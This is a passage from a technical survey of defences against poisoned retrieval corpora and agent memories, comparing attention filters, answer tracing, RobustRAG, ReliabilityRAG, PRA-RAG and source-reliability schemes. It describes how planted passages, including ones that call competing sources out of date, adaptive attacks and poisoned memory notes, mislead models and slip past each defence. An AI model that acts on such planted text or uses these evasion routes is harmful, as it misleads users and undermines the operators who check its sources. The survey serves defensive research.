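| GPT-4o | 26.6% | 9.2% | 69.8% | 63.0% |

The filter cut attack success by half to four-fifths, but it was sensitive to its settings. When it counted only the five most-attended tokens in each passage, attack success on the DeepSeek model rose from 17.0% to 20.3%. Users can't see GPT-4o's attention weights, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B's weights as a substitute.

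Whether the filter is worth using depends on how common attacks are. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy under attack by 5.8 points, from 55.6% to 61.4%, but lowered accuracy without an attack by 6.8 points. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if attackers targeted more than about half of all questions. With Llama 3.1, accuracy under attack rose from 21.0% to 57.4%, and the threshold is about one question in ten. An operator might still accept lower overall accuracy if a planted falsehood would do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

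An attacker who knows about the filter can write passages that attract less attention. Choudhary and colleagues built such attacks, which succeeded up to 35% of the time. The attacker needed full access to the model and the other retrieved passages, and up to 10,000 seconds of computation per question. The 35% is a rough estimate because the researchers tested only 20 questions from each set.

### When a falsehood looks ordinary

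Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no retrieval-stage defence can identify an entry such as "The capital of France is Berlin" when someone asks for the capital of France. The statement is fluent, relevant and short, with no strange words for a perplexity filter to find and no added words for RAGMask to hide. Their reason is that retrievers learn which texts are similar in meaning, not what answer a text will produce.

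Choudhary and colleagues' argument avoids part of this objection because it concerns the entry's influence rather than its wording. The statement about Berlin has to outweigh the passages that say Paris, however ordinary it looks. But this holds only if enough passages say Paris. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages, that the honest passages agree on the correct answer, and that at least two of them state it.

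Ordinary retrieval often violates the last assumption because, as Zhang and colleagues found, few of the top results may be relevant. If a planted entry is the only one that answers the question, it can determine the answer without having to outweigh other entries. It will receive a lot of attention, but so would a legitimate entry in the same position.

An attacker can also break the first assumption by filling most of the top-k, as Zou and colleagues did. When every passage makes the same false claim, none has to have more influence than the others, and their attention scores may be almost equal. GuardRAG is better suited to this case because it checks for agreement, but that signal weakens as the attacker varies the texts more.

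Even when all the assumptions hold, unusual influence doesn't show that an entry is false. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive yesterday, and the retriever returns one article about the change and nine older pages that name the previous executive. To answer correctly, the generator must give the new article more weight than the older pages. The article would then look to an attention filter like a CorruptRAG entry, which also states that competing texts are out of date. If the filter removed it, the generator would name the previous executive, which is the kind of error retrieval is supposed to prevent.

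A small minority of entries can't overturn a well-supported answer without unusual influence, which detectors can often measure. Detectors are therefore most useful for questions that many independent sources answer, and least useful for obscure or fast-changing subjects. They also do little to catch honest mistakes. For example, a well-written 2016 article about a president who has since left office has normal perplexity and belongs to no suspicious group. If the other retrieved articles are equally old, it needs no unusual influence to produce an outdated answer.

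Choudhary and colleagues also raise the possibility that an attack might leave a trace that would take too much computation to find, and nobody has ruled this out.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a false entry gets past every check, someone may still notice the wrong answer. If the system recorded which entries it retrieved, the operator can then trace the answer to the entries responsible and delete them. This is easier than detection in one way, because the operator can check whether an entry supports the answer known to be wrong, rather than whether it is unusual.

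*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method called RAGForensics. After a user or the system flags an answer as suspicious, RAGForensics uses a language model with specially written prompts to find the texts in the corpus that led to that answer.

Their own method, TRACE, tries to find the attacker's answer before the generator responds. For each retrieved document, it calculates how strongly each token affects the model's tendency to begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:". The influence of token i is

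‖∇ᵢ log P(y | document)‖

where y is that opening phrase and the gradient ∇ᵢ shows how sensitive its probability is to the token's embedding. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. If the same phrase appears in enough documents, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of the opening words. It raises an alert if influential words again recur across documents.

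If five planted texts all name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI, "Tim Cook" should recur among the influential words. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE found at least part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of attacks on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. An operator could then search the whole corpus for that claim, including entries the retriever didn't return for that query.

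TRACE flagged 88.1% of the poisoned sets and 13.2% of the clean ones at a more balanced setting, which required a phrase to recur in four of the five documents. Chen and colleagues warn that false alarms will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If an attacker targets one question in 1,000, a million questions will produce about 880 correct alerts and 131,000 false ones, or roughly 150 false alarms for each attack found. They therefore recommend TRACE as a first check before a closer investigation.

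The problem is worse when clean passages agree with each other. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE wrongly flagged 39.2% of the trials. In most of these false alarms, the answer TRACE attributed to the attacker was the correct one.

The TRACE paper also compares TRACE with its own version of RAGForensics. TRACE identified 95% to 100% of the attacks, against 85% to 99% for RAGForensics, and was faster. The comparison used TRACE's most sensitive setting and gave no false-positive rates for either method, so it doesn't show which one would waste less of an investigator's time on false alarms.

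An operator who knows the wrong answer still has to work out which entries to delete. A fact-checking article may repeat a false claim to refute it, so a search for the claim will find the article along with the poison. Removing each suspect entry in turn and generating the answer again can help tell the two apart, because the article should make the false answer less likely. After deleting an entry, the operator should also repeat the original question, because the entry retrieved in its place may make the same claim.

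Agents make the clean-up harder because they can write new poisoned entries after retrieving old ones, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests. The new entries may describe the agent's own actions without repeating the attacker's words, so a search for the original claim could miss them. To find them, the operator would need a record of which entries the agent had read before writing each new one.

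## Limiting the influence of any few entries

An operator can protect a system without working out which entries are bad, by making sure that a few entries can't change the answer. This property is bounded influence. For a question Q, a corpus D and a limit of e added entries, it means that

answer(Q, D ∪ G) = answer(Q, D), for every set G of at most e entries

The limit holds even if the added entries are fluent and on topic and the retriever returns them every time, because only their number matters. It also covers honest mistakes, since the formula doesn't depend on why someone added an entry.

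The idea predates its use in RAG. Jia and colleagues (2022) proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers already have some of this protection because they take a vote. For example, if the five honest messages closest to a scam are all labelled "spam", the e-mail filter described earlier will still label the scam correctly after an attacker plants any two messages, because the vote will be at least three to two for spam.

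A generator that reads ten passages in one prompt has no guaranteed limit on any passage's influence, because one passage can change how it treats the other nine. CorruptRAG does this with entries that describe the competing texts as out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits each passage's influence by isolating it from the others.

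### Answering separately, then combining

RobustRAG divides the top-k passages into groups, with one passage per group by default. The generator answers the question from each group separately, and RobustRAG combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. Even if it says that the other texts are out of date, this has no effect on answers generated without it.

Larger groups give the generator more information for each answer but leave fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, and putting all ten in one group is ordinary RAG.

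Combining the answers is harder than counting votes because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. If a generator merged all ten answers, the corrupted one could mislead it again. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this problem.

Their first method counts keywords. The generator replies "I don't know" when a group contains nothing relevant, and the system ignores those replies. It extracts the informative words and phrases from the others and counts each keyword at most once per reply. It then keeps the keywords whose count is at least

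μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of replies that gave an answer, and α and β are settings (0.2 and 3 for short answers). Finally, the generator answers the question from the surviving keywords alone, without seeing any passages. Because a keyword counts only once per reply, repetition inside a passage gains nothing. Xiang and colleagues' simulated attacker repeated a false claim ten times in one passage, and it could still add only one to the count.

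The second method combines the answers as the generator writes them. At each step, the generator predicts the next token separately from each group, giving every possible token a probability. The system adds each token's probabilities across the groups and chooses the token with the highest total. If that total exceeds the second-highest total by no more than a threshold η, the system instead uses the token that the generator would predict without any passages.

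Suppose "Everest" has a total of 5.1 from the honest passages and "K2" has 0.9. A planted passage can add at most 1 to K2's total, so it can reduce Everest's lead from 4.2 to no less than 3.2. This method needs the model's token probabilities at every step. Getting them from GPT-3.5 would have taken too many calls, so Xiang and colleagues tested only keyword counting on that model.

### The certificate

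Certified robustness puts a number on the worst that an attacker can do. Let M(r, a) be the score of a response r when the correct answer is a, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A certificate is a number τ for which

M(r′, a) ≥ τ, for every response r′ that the system could give after any k′ insertions

The largest such τ is the score in the worst case. Researchers can't establish it by testing attacks, because there are infinitely many possible passages and an untested one might do more damage. They have to derive τ from how the system combines its answers. The result holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, the model and the question.

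The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the question asks for the highest mountain, k is 10, and the attacker inserts two passages. These can push out only the two lowest-ranked passages, so the top eight benign ones remain. If five of those produce a vote for Everest, one produces a vote for K2 and two produce no vote, Everest leads by four. The attacker can at best add two votes for K2, which makes the result five to three. Everest is certain to win because its lead is larger than the number of inserted passages.

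With four insertions, only the top six benign passages remain. If four yield the answer Everest, one yields K2 and one yields no answer, Everest leads by three votes. Four more votes for K2 would let it win five to four, so there is no guarantee and the question gets a τ of 0. The proof can't rule out a successful attack, though a real one might still fail.

An attacker can do more by editing existing passages than by inserting new ones, because one edit can move a vote from Everest to K2. Everest would have to lead by more than four votes among the original ten passages to still win after two edits.

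Keyword counting needs a longer check. Suppose an attacker inserts one passage, and seven of the nine remaining passages give an answer, six saying Everest and one K2. If the planted passage also gives an answer, n is 8 and the threshold is 1.6. "Everest" always survives because it has at least six votes. "Fuji", which no honest passage mentions, can get only one vote, so it never survives. "K2" already has one vote, so the attacker can decide whether it gets a second and survives. Leaving aside any other words in the replies, the generator can receive only two keyword lists, "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "K2". The researchers run it on both and take the lower score. When the attacker can decide the survival of more than 15 keywords, there are too many lists to check, and the researchers record a τ of 0.

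These calculations start from clean passages and a known correct answer, so they measure how well the defence works on a test set. An operator can't use them to check whether the answer to a live question is safe.

### What RobustRAG guarantees in practice

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each question set and ten passages per question from Google Search. The certified column in the table gives the share of questions that RobustRAG is certain to answer correctly after an attacker inserts any one passage. All figures are for keyword counting.

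| Generator and question set | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 8.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | 2.0% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 2.0% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 10.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 24.6% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

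Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero because nothing limits how much one passage can change its answer. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 38% on RealtimeQA without lowering clean accuracy. But with GPT-3.5, it lowered clean accuracy on the same questions by nine points.

A model that never searches the corpus can't be misled by it, so the no-retrieval column gives a baseline accuracy that holds however many entries are poisoned. On RealtimeQA, RobustRAG's certified accuracy is far higher than this baseline. On Natural Questions, however, Mistral-7B got 30% right from memory, while RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 26% with keyword counting and 29% with summed probabilities. An operator who cared only about the worst case would have done slightly better without retrieval, but would have given up a clean accuracy of about 61%.

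Known attacks did much less damage than the certificate allows for. When Xiang and colleagues inserted a PoisonedRAG text, ordinary RAG with Mistral-7B answered 16% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 80%. RobustRAG with keyword counting answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%. Its accuracy under the best possible attack must therefore lie somewhere between the certified 38% and the measured 72%.

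The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains power. If the attacker modifies a passage instead of inserting one, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA drops from 38% to 28% with keyword counting and from 37% to 23% with summed probabilities. Certified accuracy reaches zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages.

Isolating passages also makes it harder to answer questions that need several of them together. If a question asks where a film's director was born, one passage may name the director while another gives the birthplace. Neither answers the question alone, so the generator may reply "I don't know" to both. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones. The loss of accuracy may vary by model. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, in which RobustRAG lowered Vicuna-7B's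 clean accuracy from 55% to 44%, while Mistral-7B scored 57% with RobustRAG and 55% with ordinary RAG.

Keyword counting also makes long answers worse, because a list of keywords leaves out most of what a passage contained. It reduced Mistral-7B's score on writing short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, as scored by a language model.

The system also has to call the generator ten times for ten passages, plus once more to write the final answer if it counts keywords. The calls are short and can run in parallel, so Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.16 to 3.65 times rather than tenfold.

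### Finding the largest group that agrees

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid losing detail by using the separate answers only to choose documents. The generator then reads the full text of the chosen documents together.

The generator first answers from each document alone, and the system drops any document that produces "I don't know". A second model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system then builds a graph whose points are the documents, with a line between two documents if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to a contradiction between their answers. It looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them (a maximum independent set). With 20 documents there are about a million possible sets, and an ordinary computer can check them all in milliseconds.

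If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. Suppose documents 1 and 3 support the answer Everest, documents 2 and 4 support Fuji, and document 5 gives no answer. Both pairs are consistent, but the system picks 1 and 3 because document 1 has the highest rank. The same rule would pick Fuji if a planted document supporting it ranked first.

If the contradiction model makes no mistakes, the method provably works whenever fewer than half of the documents are malicious. The honest documents all agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the total. Every malicious document contradicts every honest one, so any consistent set that includes a malicious document excludes all the honest ones and must be smaller.

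Real contradiction models do make mistakes, and the guarantee that allows for them is weaker than RobustRAG's. Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is free of malicious documents with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−O(k))

The chance of failure therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The result concerns which documents the system chooses, while RobustRAG's certificate concerns the answer. It also describes large k, so it doesn't give a definite probability for ten documents. To fill that gap, Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting. The chance of choosing a malicious document stayed near zero with up to about three malicious documents out of ten, or seven out of 20.

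The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction model's errors are rare and independent. With eight honest documents, the model must wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of honest pairs as contradictory. The model used scored about 91% on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Those tests also cover other kinds of judgment, so they don't show whether it meets this requirement. The independence assumption is harder to defend, because an attacker who finds wording that hides one contradiction could use it in every planted document. If a planted document gets through, the generator reads it alongside the others with no further limit on its influence.

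Some attacks may not produce a contradiction. For example, a planted review that adds a brand to a list of good cars needn't contradict reviews that recommend other brands. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted answer has to diverge from the honest ones. Their argument is more convincing for a question with one right answer than for a request for recommendations.

Their tests nevertheless show a clear practical improvement over RobustRAG. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with one poisoned document placed first or last among ten. The first three columns show accuracy, and the last three show scores out of 100 for biographies.

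| System | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, poison first | RealtimeQA, poison last | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, poison first | Biographies, poison last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

On biographies, ordinary RAG poisoned by this attack still scored higher than RobustRAG. The order reversed when the planted document carried an injected instruction instead of false claims. With such a document in last place, ordinary RAG's score fell to 9.8, while RobustRAG scored 61.4 and ReliabilityRAG 79.

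### Sampling by rank

Checking every set becomes impractical with 50 documents, so Shen and colleagues developed a second version that samples. It draws two documents at random, has the generator answer from them, and repeats this 20 times. Each document is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. The method then finds the largest consistent set among the 20 answers and uses the documents from which the answers in that set were generated.

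These weights make the top document about 170 times as likely to be drawn as the last. A planted document in first place will appear in about four of the 20 samples, while one in fiftieth place has about a 2% chance of appearing in any. In tests on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, an injected instruction succeeded about 22% of the time from first place and 1% from fiftieth. RobustRAG, which ignores rank, did better against an attack from first place.

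Shen and colleagues also calculate a guarantee for this version. If malicious documents hold a tenth of the total weight, a sample of two has a probability of 0.9², or 0.81, of being clean. The chance that at least half of the 20 samples are clean is then at least 97.86%. They describe this as the chance of a robust answer, but that holds only if the contradiction model is perfect. Their theorem for an imperfect model requires that at most a fifth of the samples contain poison, and the expected share here is 19%, just under that limit.

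Whether rank deserves this trust depends on how it is produced. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where companies have spent more than two decades making it hard for manipulators to reach the top results. A year earlier, Xiang and colleagues had refused to rely on rank or dates because attackers can manipulate both. They are clearly right about systems that rank entries by similarity alone, where a well-written poisoned entry is likely to rank first. Shen and colleagues' experiments show what happens if poison ranks low, but they don't test whether it will, because the researchers reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance and chose the position of each planted document themselves.

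### Averaging over combinations

PRA-RAG limits influence before the generator writes anything. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible combinations of three. It represents each combination by joining its three passages' embeddings end to end. It then selects the most central combination, the one with the smallest radius that covers more than half of the 56. The generator receives an average of that combination's three embeddings, weighted by each passage's similarity to the question, instead of the passages' text. GPT models accept only text, so Tan and colleagues used Llama 3 to convert the average into text for them.

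The method depends on clean combinations being the majority. With K passages, ε of them poisoned, and combinations of size n, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. One poisoned passage among eight leaves 35 clean combinations out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20, so the condition fails when a quarter of the passages are poisoned. A simple vote among the eight could still have a clear honest majority. Mixing passages before comparing them spreads the poison, because one bad passage affects every combination that contains it.

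In their main tests, Tan and colleagues describe 20% of the retrieved passages as poisoned. This was one passage out of eight, because they rounded 1.6 down. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B under the PoisonedRAG attack.

| System | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: attack success | MS MARCO: accuracy | MS MARCO: attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: attack success |
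|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26% | 46% | 33% | 18% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 66% | 9% | 66% | 12% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 63% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG almost eliminated the attacker's answers, but its accuracy was below RobustRAG's, especially on HotpotQA. With Vicuna-7B, it did better than RobustRAG on both accuracy and attack success for all three question sets. On MS MARCO, for example, it had 68% accuracy and 1% attack success, compared with 40% and 7% for RobustRAG. It was also faster with Mistral-7B, taking about six seconds per question while RobustRAG took about 26. But with 16 passages, which give 560 combinations, it took more than a minute until the researchers limited it to a random sample of 200 combinations.

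The guarantee behind these results says little about the answer. It limits how far poison can move the chosen embedding, measured as an angle:

d(F(X), F(X′)) ≤ 3R̂

Here F(X) and F(X′) are the embeddings of the combinations chosen before and after poisoning, and R̂ is a radius that allows for the poisoned combinations. For Vicuna-7B on MS MARCO, the average limit was 1.91 radians, or about 109 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so the guarantee would permit the poison to replace the chosen embedding with an unrelated one. Even a small change in angle could matter, since replacing one name in a passage can reverse the answer while barely moving the embedding.

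Tan and colleagues also contradict themselves about what the method assumes. In describing the attacker, they say that clean and poisoned passages needn't be geometrically separate, but in their appendix they say that choosing a clean combination requires such separation. The appendix seems to be right. In a further test with 20 passages, four of them poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time, even though only 49% of the combinations of three and 28% of the combinations of five were clean. The majority condition failed in both cases, so the defence must have worked because the poisoned combinations looked different from the clean ones. An attacker could remove much of that difference by copying a clean passage and changing one detail, and the tests did not include an attack designed for this defence.

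### Do honest passages outnumber planted ones?

All three defences need more good evidence than bad. Xiang and colleagues state this most precisely, saying that the benign passages useful for answering the question must outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a person relying on the same passages couldn't answer accurately. They consider the premise reasonable for web search, where an attacker may get one page into the top results but is unlikely to control most of them.

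The word "useful" makes the premise much harder to satisfy. Shen and colleagues found that an average of 26% of their retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word on RealtimeQA, 31% on Natural Questions and 19% on TriviaQA, which is about three or fewer out of ten. If two of ten passages give the correct answer and the other eight abstain, a vote can survive an attacker replacing one of the abstaining passages. Replacing two produces a tie, although the attacker controls only a fifth of what the system retrieves.

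These percentages may be somewhat too low, because exact matching misses passages that use "Sagarmatha" instead of "Everest", and because Shen and colleagues used search-result snippets, which often cut off the relevant sentence. But the finding agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier count of relevant texts. It also probably explains much of the gap between RobustRAG's clean and certified accuracy, because many questions have enough support for a correct answer but too small a lead to guarantee one.

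The shortage of useful documents also affects how to interpret the tests with several planted documents. Shen and colleagues ran these tests on a cleaned version of the data, in which they replaced every document lacking the answer with a paraphrase of one that contained it. With four planted documents out of ten, ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. This is a fair comparison of the two methods, but in the original data four planted documents would usually have outnumbered the useful ones.

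Voting fails most clearly on rare topics. If only the parish website says when a village hall opened, the correct date gets one vote, and a single planted passage can match it. The operator could require at least three supporting passages before the system answers, but the system would then refuse most questions about the village, and a refusal may be enough for the attacker.

Limiting the influence of any few entries works only when wrong entries are few, and copying can make them numerous without any attacker. If eight news sites repeat a wrong date from the same agency report, the wrong date wins the vote, and two or three correct articles can't change the answer. The same thing happens when a fact has just changed and most pages still give the old one. The limit applies to true entries as well as false ones, so the first few corrections have little effect.

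The premise also fails when an attacker dominates the retrieved passages, as in Zou and colleagues' main test. Retrieving more passages raises the number the attacker has to plant, but this helps only if each extra one is difficult or expensive to add. It may be very hard to get six pages into Google's top ten, but uploading six files to a shared company folder takes a minute. An agent's memory may also multiply the poisoned entries without further effort from the attacker, as it did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

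Copied errors and mass planting can both get past these defences because the defences count entries, not independent sources. Counting independent sources would give the eight news sites one vote between them, and an attacker's six files one vote between them. To do this, the system has to know who wrote each entry and what it was copied from.

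## Provenance: judging an entry by its source

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from, who wrote it and how it entered the corpus. A system could use this record to count an attacker's six files as one source, or to prefer a statistics office to an anonymous forum. The record's value depends on whether the recorded origin is authentic, the source is usually right, and the source is entitled to affect the decision.

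Suppose an accounts agent reads an e-mail saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The e-mail is authentic if the supplier sent it, and the supplier is reliable if its messages are usually correct. Even an authentic e-mail from a reliable supplier may not be entitled to redirect a payment, because company policy requires a call to a known phone number. This entitlement resembles a court's legal authority.

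### Labels and signatures

The simplest approach is to label each entry with its type of source and trust some types more than others. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number:

score = similarity × λ

One scheme multiplies an entry's similarity by a weight λ for its source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for governments, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for machine-generated text. A machine-generated post with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.27, while a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.57.

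The test corpus had 120 health documents, 10 of which contained false or misleading medical claims. Over ten queries, the number of these documents among the 50 results fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose for two queries. The test also favoured the method, because every false document had an accurate, low-trust label. If an attacker labelled the machine-generated post as peer-reviewed, its score would rise from 0.27 to 0.86.

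A digital signature makes an origin harder to fake. The publisher signs a text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers only the original text, so when an agent saves a summary of a signed page to its memory, the software around the model has to attach the page's origin to the summary.

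A shared log can protect a source's reliability score from later tampering. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that registers each source's owner with a pair of keys and records every change to the source's score on a blockchain, a log that many computers keep jointly. As long as most of those computers are honest, no single administrator can quietly raise a favoured source's score. But if users mark a false answer as correct, the blockchain records that mistake too.

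### Reliability from checked answers

If someone can check a source's answers, the operator can estimate its reliability from the results. A common method starts with a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible reliability is. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before the first check. Each right answer then adds one to the first number and each wrong answer adds one to the second. Starting from Beta(α,β), the estimate is

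reliability = (α + right) / (α + β + right + wrong)

A source that starts at Beta(1,1) and is right 8 times and wrong twice reaches Beta(9,3), so its estimated reliability is 9/12, or 75%. This is lower than its raw score of 80% because the starting distribution pulls the estimate towards 50% when there is little evidence. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 9/13, or about 69%.

With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the estimate would be about 79%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points instead of 12. A system that stores only the percentage can't distinguish a short record from a long one.

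### Reliability from agreement

Checking answers by hand is slow, so Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability by comparing sources with one another. Their system, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. Write test questions from the documents, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and answer each one separately from each source's documents.
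2. Give every source a weight of 1, and for each question choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Calculate each source's reliability, wᵢ, as the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Convert the reliability into a new weight, vᵢ = N·wᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new weights until they settle.

To answer a user's question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable, stops once four have given an answer, and takes a weighted vote.

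In one example from the RA-RAG paper, six sources had documents about when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Three gave no answer, two said November 2018, and one correctly said November 2017. The 2018 date would win a plain vote. But RA-RAG estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 26% and 32%, which gives them weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The correct source, at 89%, has a weight of 4.34, so its answer wins.

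A filter also changes an answer to "I don't know" when the source's documents don't support it. Otherwise a bad source could get credit for an answer the generator could have given without it. In one test, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

Hwang and colleagues then simulated nine sources, each with relevant documents for 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B.

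| System | One bad source | Four bad sources | Seven bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.6% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Plain vote among sources | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that knew each source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. The bad sources did not cooperate, which explains the apparent conflict with the rule that honest evidence has to outnumber false evidence. Each one picked its false answer at random from a list of nine, so with seven bad sources, the correct answer got about 1.5 votes on average and each false answer about 0.4.

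If the seven had agreed on a false answer, it would have received about 3.8 votes. RA-RAG would then have rated the seven as reliable and the two honest sources as unreliable, and each repetition would have reinforced the mistake. The result is good evidence that RA-RAG works against scattered errors, but it doesn't apply to a coordinated attack or to several sites copying the same error.

The method also worked fairly well on real sources with plenty of independent coverage. Using Google News, Hwang and colleagues estimated one politician's reliability at 17.5%, while fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of the collected claims true. The figures were 53.9% and 60.6% for a second politician, and 66.0% and 73.8% for a social media account that posts breaking news. RA-RAG judged that account's individual posts less accurately because fewer sources had covered such recent events.

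### Updating trust while the system runs

RA-RAG estimates reliability before users arrive and has to repeat the process to notice a change. Lu and colleagues instead update the scores after each answer, using feedback from users or known correct answers:

R ← R + f(d) if the answer is right

R ← R − f(d) if the answer is wrong

Here R is the source's reliability score and f(d) measures how much document d contributed. The system favours documents from sources with higher scores when ranking search results. A separate score tracks whether the generator uses a source's documents, so an accurate source that the generator ignores needn't lose its reputation for accuracy.

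With six simulated sources of varying quality, the system performed 10.7% better than one that ignored reliability. The researchers created the errors by replacing correct answers in Wikipedia passages, so the test didn't include an attacker who might adapt to the reliability scores.

The update can also penalize the wrong source. When the correct answer is known, f(d) measures how strongly a document points to that answer. Suppose the generator reads one true document and one false one, and follows the false one. Taken literally, the rule would subtract more trust from the true document's source, because that document points more strongly to the correct answer. Updating trust safely requires knowing which entry caused the error, and a wrong answer alone does not show that.

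### Applying this to an agent's memory

If a memory stores only the sentence "ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider", the agent has no reason to doubt it. Faizan, of the security company Forcepoint, uses this example in *Beyond Prompt Injection* to propose that each memory carry its source, the type of source, its date, whether the user has confirmed it, and scores for trust and risk. TechRadar reported the proposal in August 2026 in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

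The risk score rises by 30 points for wording meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", by another 30 for an unfamiliar company, contact or web domain, and by 20 for a sensitive subject such as payments or vendors. Contradicting an existing memory adds 40 points and puts the new memory on hold. For example, if the agent already has a note naming another official travel provider, it must ask the user before storing the one about ABC.

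Holding contradictions for review stops a new falsehood from silently replacing an established fact, but only if the true entry arrived first. If the false provider is already in memory, the agent will hold the correction instead, and the user has to know which one is right.

Forcepoint published no measurements, and the rules could flag many harmless notes. The proposal's sample code uses a simpler score. It adds 25 points for a word such as "booking" and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the note, and it issues a warning at 50. An unconfirmed note that a dentist's booking line opens at nine would trigger a warning.

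*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports some measurements, but only of trust scores. SuperLocalMemory is a memory that several agents share. It records which agent wrote each entry, how the agent connected, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. By default, an agent whose trust score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries.

In simulations, each agent started at Beta(2,1), a trust score of 0.667, and performed 200 operations. Honest agents finished at about 0.95, and an agent that wrote poisoned entries finished at 0.048. Bhardwaj didn't measure how many false entries got in before the block, or whether any later answer was wrong. Trust doesn't affect the ranking of memories, so an entry that an agent wrote while it was trusted can still be retrieved after the agent loses its access.

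Scoring agents is also not enough when the falsehood comes from outside. In Torres and colleagues' attack, the user's own e-mail assistant wrote the false note, so a record of who created the entry would list the assistant. The record also has to include the e-mail's sender.

### Which sources may direct an action?

An honest and reliable source can still lack permission to decide something. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, published in March, call their version of this requirement source authorisation. It needs two pieces of information: which of the agent's inputs acted as instructions for an action, and where each of those inputs came from. In their notation, lightly adapted, an action passes if

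for every instruction x and every source s of x: s ∈ S_auth or H = 1

S_auth is the set of authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user, and H is 1 if the action serves the user's task. Actions that serve the task need an exception because people often ask agents to follow outside material. If a user asks for help with an online recipe, the agent should accept the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though nobody has authenticated the website.

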